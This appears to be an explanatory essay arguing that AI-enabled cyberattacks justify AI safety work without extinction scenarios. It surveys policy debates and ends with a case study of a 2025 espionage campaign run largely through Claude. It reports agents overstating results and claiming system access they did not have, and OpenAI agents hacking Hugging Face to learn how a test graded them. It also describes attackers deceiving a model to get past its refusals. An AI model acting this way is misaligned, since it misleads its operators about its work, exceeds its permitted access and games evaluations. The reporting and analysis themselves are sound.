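# AI-enabled cyberattacks as a reason for AI safety work that does not depend on extinction scenarios

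## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on a computer system in which artificial intelligence does some or all of the attacker's work, such as finding a flaw in a program, writing malicious code, or moving through a company's network once inside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, reports strong evidence that criminal groups and state-backed hackers both use AI this way. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and AI agents, which are models set up to take many steps, such as running programs, with little or no human direction.

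AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. Its best-known worry is that AI could one day kill everyone, and many people who hear that worry don't believe it. Cyberattacks offer another route to the same field. Somebody who gives extinction no credence at all could still look at what AI does for attackers and conclude that developers ought to test their models, guard them and release them with care. Written out, the argument has four premises:

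1. AI raises the harm that cyberattacks do, either now or within a year or two.
2. Researchers can measure the rise.
3. Work that people do as AI safety lowers the harm. This includes testing models for dangerous abilities, building safeguards such as refusals and account bans, monitoring for misuse, and releasing a model in stages.
4. None of this assumes that AI could cause extinction.

The line about extinction describes the other items on the list, and reading them shows that it is true as things stand. Any weakness in the argument lies in the claims about harm, measurement and remedy, and judging those claims requires some computer security terms.

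### From flaw to intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers did not intend, and an exploit is a program or procedure that uses one. Many vulnerabilities begin as ordinary mistakes and go unnoticed for a long time. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day. No patch (an update that removes the flaw) exists for it, so an attacker can expect almost any target that runs the software to be open to attack. A well-meaning finder tells the maker first and the public later, a practice known as coordinated disclosure, but others may use the flaw or sell it. Zero-days already sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds a decade ago, according to *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

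Releasing a patch can increase the danger for a while, because the flaw is now public and attackers build reusable tools for it. Anyone who hasn't installed the update is then exposed to far more people than before. By May 2025 the gap between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days, according to the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. Organisations take longer than that to install patches. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an account of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, reports a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38% the year before.

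Laziness is a small part of why systems go without security updates. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, lists other reasons in *Cybersecurity and AI*, which he wrote as a guest author for the Center for AI Safety. The people in charge of security may have forgotten that a system exists, its manufacturer may have gone out of business, or regulations may make it hard to alter the software in a medical device. Updates also need testing, and one update may force several more.

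AI has sped up the discovery of flaws much more than the installation of fixes, which requires people to coordinate across teams and avoid breaking things. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, along with others nobody had planted. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers and reports and found no measurable effect of AI on getting fixes deployed. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations in May 2026 to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. If more flaws come to light each month and owners install patches no faster, the number of publicly known, unfixed flaws grows, even if everyone who finds them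 means well.

An intrusion takes more than a usable flaw. The NCSC's 2016 paper divides an attack into four stages. In the survey stage, the attacker studies the target and looks for weak points. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to exploit one. Breach is the unauthorised access itself. In the last stage, which the agency calls "affect", the attacker carries out the purpose of the attack, such as copying files, moving money or shutting systems down. Persistent attackers repeat stages as they go deeper. Other schemes divide the process into more steps; Potter and colleagues use seven.

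A high score on a single skill is weak evidence that a model can carry out a whole attack, because an attack has several stages and the model can fail at any of them. Suppose a model completes each stage 90% of the time. If it gets one try per stage and the stages are independent, it completes four in a row about 66% of the time and seven in a row about 48%. Real attackers can retry, so these figures are only an illustration. When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, most evaluations tested single skills. On longer sequences, researchers had seen models issue irrelevant commands, lose track of where they were, and get stuck on simple errors until a person stepped in.

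### Who wants the harm, and who carries it out

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for a harmful purpose, with the system doing what they ask. Loss of control, in the wide sense, is harm done by an AI system acting against the intentions of those who run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats cyberattacks as malicious use and reserves "loss of control" for cases where nobody controls the system any longer and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If an agent breaks into another company's server against its owners' intentions and they switch it off the next day, that is loss of control only in the wide sense.

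Misuse can involve very different amounts of human work. A criminal may ask a model for help with a piece of code and do the rest by hand, or may give an agent a target and leave it to work alone. When a person stays in charge, the natural measure is uplift, which is how much better a human attacker does with AI than without it. An uplift study compares people who have a model with people who have, say, only the internet. This comparison suits an agent working alone much less well, because there is hardly any human performance to improve. Such an agent instead changes the number of attacks, because skilled intruders are scarce and an attack that doesn't need them can be run as often as someone will pay for the computing.

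In May 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still recorded no real-world attack carried out end to end by AI. Reports of attacks without a human operator came later that year.

An extinction scenario is an account of how AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all people. In the usual version, developers build systems that outperform people at things that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. The systems have aims that differ from people's, either because it is hard to specify what people want or because training produced an aim that matched the intended one only during training. People then fail to correct the systems, since a system with almost any aim has a reason to keep itself running and gather power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*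 (2023) lays out a longer version by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, which ends in humanity's permanent disempowerment. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) analyse a version with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Some experts find extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first.

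The literature treats both misuse of AI and loss of control over it as possible causes of human extinction, so the two terms do not separate ordinary risks from extinction risks. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies extinction scenarios according to who, if anyone, intends to kill humanity, and includes states, institutions and individuals as well as AI itself. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives accidents and misuse as one of two main pathways to extinction, with a new and highly lethal pathogen as the example. The other pathway, misaligned AI, gets more attention.

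### How firm the premises are

Attackers are known to use AI, but the evidence that AI has increased the total harm is weaker. The NCSC thought it almost certain that AI would make intrusions more frequent and more intense. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation by the US scientific advisory body, gives attackers the near-term advantage because AI shortens stages of an attack and lowers the skill needed to exploit flaws. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. Counts of attacks might be rising because of AI or because defenders have become better at noticing them. AI has so far mostly sped up old methods.

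It is easy to read too much into Verizon's breach data as evidence of AI-enabled attacks. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, which put software flaws ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. The announcement links this change to AI, but the incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, before the surge in the use of AI to find software flaws, and Help Net Security attributes the change to slow and incomplete patching.

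Because the premise about harm includes the words "or within a year or two", it can be supported by a forecast, and the agencies are more confident about where the threat is heading than about damage already done. But nobody can measure harm that hasn't happened. Researchers can measure what models are able to do now, such as which flaws a model finds and how far it gets through a simulated network, though not reliably. The National Academies consultation found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's cyber abilities, which are advancing faster than the means of measuring them. A model will score too high if it saw the test questions in training, and too low if its testers failed to draw out its full ability. Using these abilities to estimate marginal risk, the harm AI adds to what attackers could do with existing tools, requires further assumptions. The premise about measurement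 is therefore much easier to defend as a claim about what models can do than as a claim about damage.

Newman's essay for the Center for AI Safety makes the case for AI safety work without appealing to extinction. The worst cases it considers are attacks on power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. Newman wants developers to test whether a model gives attackers new abilities and, if it does, to delay its release until defences have caught up. If a model were unusually good at finding bugs, developers would first use it privately on widely used software, then release it to the public once the bugs were patched. Developers already find and block accounts that belong to known attackers, and use classifiers to detect requests for malicious code.

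These measures don't stop attackers from downloading a capable open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can run and alter) and using it where no developer can monitor them. The National Academies consultation treats controlled access as a way to gain time, but one that is unlikely to last. The extra time helps only if defenders use it, and with a median of 43 days per patch, they may not use it well.

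Much of Newman's own list of remedies is ordinary computer security, such as safer programming languages, logins that can't be phished, firewalls by default, and software that is easier to update. A sceptic could grant that AI makes attacks worse and still want all the available money spent on these measures. For the argument to hold, AI safety work must reduce harm by enough to justify its cost compared with those alternatives.

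There is also disagreement about what counts as AI safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) confines safety to non-adversarial settings, where nobody is trying to cause harm. On that definition, stopping attackers is security, so the premise about AI safety work fails whatever the evidence shows. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a much broader definition, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They contrast it with a "Catastrophic Conception", which they find in much of the field and which limits AI safety to catastrophic risks from future systems. They point out that a field's boundaries affect which research gets priority and which experts get a hearing. Work on preventing cyberattacks easily fits their broad definition. Work on the worst attacks might also fit the Catastrophic Conception,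 since Harding and Kirk-Giannini count large-scale cybersecurity breaches as catastrophic harms, and such breaches need not threaten human extinction.

### Two readings of "distinct"

Calling cyber risk a distinct reason for safety work can mean that it is a separate reason, one that would justify the work even if extinction were impossible. It can also mean that cyber risk calls for separate work, different from what extinction scenarios call for. People confuse the two, but a separate reason does not imply separate work. For example, a hospital beside a river may want a backup generator both because floods cut the power most winters and in case of war. Either reason would justify buying a generator, and the same one would serve both purposes.

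If the four premises hold, they give a reason for AI safety work that does not depend on extinction scenarios. They do not settle whether this work differs from the work meant to prevent extinction, and a good deal of money and goodwill depends on the answer. If the work is largely the same, people who fear extinction and people who dismiss it can support the same budget. If it is largely different, the cyber argument could succeed without helping research on extinction risk, and could even draw funds away from it.

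Whether a piece of safety work helps against both AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control has to be judged case by case. Tests of hacking ability serve both purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists offensive cyber abilities among those that could help an AI system stop people from regaining control. Other work serves mainly one purpose. Banning a criminal's account does not stop an agent that acts against its developer's instructions, and a method for detecting hidden aims in a model does little to prevent a thief from using an obedient one.

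## What sceptics of AI catastrophe and safety researchers agree on

If the argument from cyberattacks doesn't depend on extinction, people who reject extinction scenarios should be able to accept it. Two rival forecasts from April 2025 provide a good way to check this. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. In November 2025, these five and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft, published a list of things they all believe in the magazine Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal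 Technology*.

### Two forecasts and eleven shared points

The forecasts differ on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well, but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think it will more likely than not arrive within a decade. Their median estimates when the joint essay came out were 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. They expect progress to speed up sharply once AI automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan think such systems would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time, and that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They concede that if strong AGI is in use within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

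The joint essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none. The six list eleven points of agreement, but only one mentions cyberattacks, so most of the right-hand column below is inference.

| Shared point | Bearing on cyber risk |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Indirect: AI would mostly be a tool in an attacker's hands |
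| Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal | None |
| AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | None |
| AI may still fail at mundane tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | None |
| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | None |
| Alignment, or getting AI to behave as people intend, is an unsolved problem | Indirect: people should limit how much power they give any system |
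| AI must not have autonomous control over critical systems | Indirect: a hijacked system could do less damage |
| Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial | Indirect: auditors could test for hacking ability |
| Governments must build the capacity to follow the AI industry | Indirect: they could evaluate models and coordinate defences |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Direct: defenders can use AI against cyberattacks |
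| A secret, rapid jump in AI abilities would be bad | Indirect: outsiders would learn sooner of new abilities and incidents |

The six assume that cyberattacks are a risk. They don't estimate how large the risk is, compare it with other risks or call for research on it, so their essay can't serve as a joint statement about cyber risk.

Sceptics and safety researchers both expected that, until strong AGI, AI wouldn't be able to operate on its own for long periods, which would have kept a person involved in most attacks. That forecast began to look doubtful. Less than a year later, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discussed hundreds of OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how a test was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan offered their reading of such incidents as a middle ground between the cybersecurity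 and AI safety communities.

### Why Kapoor and Narayanan put the defences downstream

The essay Kapoor and Narayanan wrote by themselves for the Knight First Amendment Institute is better evidence that sceptics accept the threat. In it, they are more concerned about people who use AI for their own ends than about a superintelligence, and they give cyberwarfare as one example of such use.

Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and that further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the question. AI-enabled cyberattacks aren't speculative in this sense, because they have already happened. So Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection to extinction scenarios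 doesn't apply to the case for safety work based on cyberattacks.

Sceptics and safety researchers disagree about where to stop the attacker. Developers try to prevent misuse largely by training models to refuse harmful requests. Kapoor and Narayanan think refusals will always be brittle, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money). Each task in an attack can be harmless by itself, and only the attacker knows how the tasks fit together. Refusing everything that might help an attack would make a model useless for a lot of legitimate work, but a less strict model would still help a careful attacker.

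A model could better judge the purpose of a request if it knew more about the user, for instance from their search history. Kapoor and Narayanan reject this because it violates least privilege, a basic rule of computer security that gives each part of a system only the access it needs. It would also create a new store of personal data that someone could steal.

Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want the main defences "downstream" of the model, at the points where an attack meets its target. Defences against phishing include email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training. These have improved over decades of use against human attackers, and they work about as well whether a person or a model wrote the email. Kapoor and Narayanan still see some use in having models refuse harmful requests, because refusals put off casual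 attackers.

Both groups also count AI as one of the defences. Google finds more flaws in open-source software now that it has added language models to its testing tools. If developers made their models useless for finding flaws, defenders would lose that help, while determined attackers could train models of their own.

They favour a general policy of resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. They contrast it with nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can get powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. They doubt that governments could enforce such limits for long. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. Limits would also leave fewer suppliers, and a flaw in one model would then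 affect every product built on it, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. A society that had relied on keeping AI scarce would also be badly prepared if a powerful model leaked.

### The case for acting at the developer

The AI Futures Project replied for the *AI 2027* side later in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It accepts that monitoring and downstream controls are valuable while AI is close to human level. Beyond that level, it expects the comparison with phishing filters to fail, because ordinary computer security assumes that defenders know for certain who some of their friends are, that attackers spend less on any one target than a state would, and that the legal order survives the attack. None of these assumptions would hold against a hostile superintelligence. The reply draws a comparison with espionage, where an agency with good computer security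 still has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal.

That argument is about misaligned superintelligence, so it gives people who doubt superintelligence no reason to restrict anything. But one of the assumptions is already weakening for a more ordinary reason. If AI agents do the work of skilled intruders, criminals can put a level of effort into each target that only states could before. A Just Security article on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, similarly argues that many more governments and criminal groups could gain access to high-end hacking. Downstream defences that work against today's criminals may not work against attackers with that access.

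A developer can see an account's history, and a series of requests can reveal a purpose that no single request does. This weakens the claim that a model can't judge purpose, which is most convincing for a single request. However, attackers can spread their requests over many accounts or switch to an open-weight model.

When discussing restrictions, the reply questions whether the spread of AI makes governments better able to respond to a shock. It compares AI to finance, where a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups after a large attack would find it easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The AI Futures Project denies wanting to ban open-source AI while leaving companies alone, and expects company models to become dangerous long before open ones do.

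Most defenders of restriction in cybersecurity claim less than this. Just Security describes limits on the release of Mythos as a way to gain time, since other developers are likely to build similar models and Chinese companies have repeatedly caught up within months. Critics doubt that the extra time justifies the drawbacks of restriction. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that giving selected organisations early access does not stop attackers, who can get capable models elsewhere, and shuts out the defenders who weren't selected. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, adds that heavier safeguards and release rules make it harder for start-ups and independent researchers to build defences. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, expects attackers and defenders to use the same abilities.

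Kapoor and Narayanan oppose limits on AI that finds software flaws, partly because they think it tends to help defenders more than attackers. They argue that limits would be counterproductive unless this offence-defence balance changes. If the National Academies consultation is right that attackers have the near-term advantage, that condition is met for now, and this reason for opposing limits is much weaker. Their other reason, that limits can't be enforced for long, is unaffected.

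### Other sceptics who take the threat seriously

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, worries about security partly because he has a low opinion of the technology. In August 2025, Marcus and Hamiel warned in *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare* that AI coding tools were filling software with vulnerabilities. The post's introduction includes a rhetorical question about whether anyone would want to write code twice as fast if it made their system 10 or 100 times as likely to be hacked, though these figures are not measurements. The warning is about attackers exploiting AI as a weak point, which is a different problem from attackers using AI.

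A year later Marcus was also concerned about AI that carries out attacks itself. *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (Brangham and Norris, 31 August 2026) reported his reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion. He found it alarming, though he still said the agents were "fundamentally not actually that smart", and he put much of the blame on OpenAI for not watching them. He wanted binding standards that are updated as best practice changes, with criminal liability for developers that ignore them and cause harm.

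Others accept the threat and draw nearly the opposite conclusion. The software engineer Ian Duncan thinks the AI risk worth worrying about is cheap hacking of brittle infrastructure, not a rogue superintelligence. But in *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) also accuses a handful of companies of using fear to keep everyone else from having the technology. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, written in September after researchers had briefed US senators on dangers to humanity, Lee (2026) asked which of the people who quote high odds of doom had cashed out their retirement savings, and complained that nobody from cybersecurity had been at the briefing. The savings question tests how sincerely people hold a belief and has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

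Some people on the safety side rank the risks similarly. *Monday AI Radar 19*, a newsletter from spring 2026, called cybersecurity the biggest short-term AI risk. It said major disruption to several critical systems was possible that year, but that this was not an extinction-level risk. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than 100 signatories of an open letter about a "limited window" to prepare.

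Wide agreement of this kind can come partly from loose claims. In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, Lawson (2026) criticised an October 2026 post in which Marcus wrote that US banks were "taking hits" from AI agents. One of the reports behind the post described a rise in AI agents accessing bank accounts, not a rise in attacks on banks. Lawson thinks that influential people in the AI debate use cyber incidents to support stories they already believed. Sceptics of extinction scenarios can exaggerate too, and they should scrutinise the cyber argument as closely as they do forecasts of doom.

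### How much safety research was about extinction

People who dismiss AI safety often assume that the field exists to prevent extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, checked this assumption against published research. In a search that ended on 1 November 2023, they looked in Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined terms for AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". This produced 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. They excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, showed no clear concern with making it safe, or applied only to one narrow field, which left 383.

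They sorted these papers into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning models that fail on messy or unusual data. The next groups covered lack of monitoring, badly specified systems, weak control over a system's goals, agents that do damage while learning by trial and error, deliberate attacks on models, and conditions that change after training. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", contained the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) says that "a very small fraction" of the papers were explicitly about extinction and that roughly two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk.

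This shows that much safety research is useful even if extinction is impossible, but it is weaker evidence of why people did the research. A search for "robust" returns many ordinary engineering papers by people who may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out most preprints and all online forums, where people who fear extinction do much of their writing, a limitation they acknowledge. Fear of extinction may also lead a researcher to study how to keep an AI system open to correction, even if the paper never mentions that fear.

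The field has also changed since 2023. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) is a newer count that covers all 55,794 papers three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 on. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety from their titles and abstracts. About nine in ten of those appeared in 2024 or later, after Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished their search. The largest topic was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, with 657 papers. Four topics close to the work that the cyber argument supports (attacking models to find their weaknesses, safeguards, tests for dangerous abilities, and monitoring) total 593 papers, about a quarter of the safety papers. The count doesn't separate hacking from other kinds of misuse.

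It has no score for relevance to extinction either, because language models judged this poorly and people sometimes disagreed with one another. Funding and affiliation give a rough hint about motive. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a safety organisation or funder on the researchers' list. In 2026, 150 of 954 were. Most of the growth has come from outside the groups that people associate with extinction risk.

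People who do fear extinction make a similar observation, but as a complaint. The AI Futures Project estimated that papers on issues such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major conferences. It also compared the more than 400 people Microsoft reported working on responsible AI with roughly 125 researchers working on extinction risk or alignment across all companies. The figure of 125 is projected from a 2022 estimate, so it is very rough.

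### Agreeing on the threat but not on the remedy

Agreeing that AI makes cyberattacks worse may be of little use if one side wants to restrict AI and the other wants to make it more widely available. How much this difference matters depends on the safety work in question.

Both sides support testing. The Asterisk essay calls for independent auditors to evaluate frontier models during and at the end of training. Both sides also support monitoring, at least through incident reports and research on misuse, and Kapoor and Narayanan complain that little is known about how attackers actually use AI. They accept refusals and similar safeguards as a minor defence. The two sides disagree mainly about withholding a model or releasing it only to some people. The AI Futures Project described Kapoor and Narayanan as "maybe 75% allies", citing shared support for transparency rules, whistleblower protection,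 incident reporting and international cooperation.

People's beliefs about extinction don't predict very well which remedies they favour, either. Marcus and Duncan both worry about security, but one wants criminal liability for developers while the other fears that a few companies will end up owning the technology.

A more serious problem for the argument is that Kapoor and Narayanan don't think the threat calls for much AI-specific work. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they welcome any urgency that AI adds to fixing old weaknesses, but they think relabelling existing risks as AI risks and prioritising AI-specific measures would be "highly counterproductive". On this view, AI-enabled attacks are mostly a reason to spend more on ordinary security.

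Evidence could narrow this disagreement. Researchers can find out whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new model, how long an open-weight model takes to match it, and what defenders do in the meantime. A sceptic who learned that a three-month delay in releasing a model had let hospitals fix their worst security flaws would have a reason to support the next delay without changing their mind about superintelligence.

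Such evidence wouldn't fully resolve the disagreement, because those who expect superintelligence would have another reason to favour restriction even if defenders were winning. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that releasing open models and spreading AI widely for defence would help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend doing it anyway, cautiously, while preparing to change course. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they wrote that common ground on policy matters more than agreement in beliefs, and that even the relatively easy measures would be a huge challenge in practice.

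## The 2025 espionage campaign run largely by Claude

Much of the public evidence about how attackers use AI comes from the companies that make the models. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that hackers had used its Claude models to do most of the work of breaking into businesses and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group", its label for people who abuse AI) and is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsors it.

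The hackers went after about 30 organisations in several countries, according to Anthropic's full report, which has the same title. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts the number at "as many as four" and reports that the hackers stole sensitive information in some of them. Anthropic didn't name the victims. It told the newspaper that the hackers hadn't breached the US government, but wouldn't say whether they had tried.

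In August, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described a less automated case, in which a criminal used Claude Code, a product that lets the model write and run programs, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The scheme may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Demands mostly ran from $75,000 to $500,000, and Claude studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to ask for. According to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, Anthropic contrasted the case with the espionage campaign, saying that people had still been "very much in the loop". Both descriptions could be true if a person directed each step and Claude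 carried it out, but they show how loosely people use words like "autonomous".

### What people still did

GTG-1002 also used Claude Code. People chose the targets and decided when to move from studying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen login details to get further into it, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that each operation needed perhaps four to six such decisions. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

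People first had to build the software that gave Claude its tasks and kept track of the results. Klein called this the hardest part of the system in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

The operators had good reason to check Claude's work, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude would claim to have entered an internal system when it hadn't. Checking for these errors took some of the time that automation had saved. Anthropic considered the errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though reports of attacks with no human operator followed in 2026.

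Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the hackers deceived it about what the work was for, and Anthropic caught them through monitoring. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, described the detection to Congress in December 2025, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). An automated system flagged suspicious activity and human investigators took over, both within two weeks of the first attack that Anthropic could confirm. Over the next ten days they banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic also gave technical details to other AI developers and improved its own detection systems.

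### What the 80 to 90% measures

The best-known claim about the campaign is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but it isn't clear what this is a percentage of. Anthropic's full report applies the figure to "tactical" work, as opposed to strategic supervision. The shorter announcement applies it to the whole campaign, and Graham's oral testimony applies it to work that people previously had to do. The human share could be much larger if, for example, the campaign includes the weeks or months that people may have spent building the software.

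Anthropic inferred the figure from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but the report doesn't show the calculation. At the peak, requests often arrived several times a second. That speed is good evidence that no person was typing them, but weaker evidence that the model was making the choices, because ordinary scripts also work faster than people. The announcement originally gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, an error Anthropic corrected the next day. *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article by Rob T. Lee for the security training organisation SANS, still repeated the incorrect speed after the December hearing.

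In the two examples with timings, the operator accounts for about 14% of the total time if the operator's longest time is paired with Claude's shortest, and about 1% if the operator's shortest is paired with Claude's longest. By this rough measure, Claude's share is at least as high as Anthropic's estimate suggests. But ten minutes of human judgement may matter more than an hour of machine work, and a measure based on time or activity also counts the hours Claude spent producing false results towards its share.

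Even an exact figure for AI's share of the work would not measure how much harm AI added. If a spy agency would have broken into the same four organisations anyway, using its own staff and ordinary tools, AI could do 90% of the work and add nothing to the damage. But suppose a gang can do everything except one difficult step. A model that does only that step, perhaps 5% of the work, accounts for all of the damage, because the attack would have failed without it.

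The expected harm from a group's intrusions is roughly

$$\text{harm} = \text{attempts} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{damage per success}.$$

The 80 to 90% figure doesn't measure any of these three quantities, though saving labour could allow more attempts. Graham's preliminary estimate that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team is closer to a measure of uplift. If a shortage of skilled people limits a group and Claude is equally useful on every target, the group could attempt about ten times as many intrusions with the same staff. Nobody outside the group behind the campaign knows whether it attempted more intrusions than it would have without Claude. There is also no record of a human team attacking the same targets to compare with the campaign's four successes in about 30 attempts.

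The ten-person estimate may also restate the percentage. One manager with ten workers is 9% of the staff, close to the 10 to 20% of the effort that Anthropic attributes to people.

### The dispute over Anthropic's account

Nearly everything known about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, and security researchers soon complained that they couldn't check it. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which reports of this kind usually include. These are technical traces, such as web domains and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, found nothing in the report that defenders could act on and pointed out that existing products already detect the techniques it describes. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders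 still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted Anthropic's account. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he refuses to believe that attackers can get models to do things that nobody else can.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, questioned Anthropic's motives. Senator Chris Murphy had reacted to the disclosure by calling for tougher AI regulation, as The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* recounts. LeCun told Murphy he was being manipulated by people who wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes LeCun accusing Anthropic of frightening people with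 "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had made a similar accusation in October, before the disclosure.

A company's motive to exaggerate is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the company exaggerated. Anthropic's requests to Congress only partly fit LeCun's accusation. Graham asked for government testing of models, more sharing of threat information, transparency standards for the largest developers, and limits on advanced chip sales to China. None of these would ban open models, although chip limits would hold back Chinese companies that release them. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta had released open models.

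Disclosure also had a downside for Anthropic, which had to admit that its product had helped spies break into organisations. Within two weeks the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) had written to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking him to testify. LeCun's later comments suggest that he objected mainly to restrictions on access. In June 2026, TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reported that he had criticised the US for blocking foreigners from Anthropic's models, saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no".

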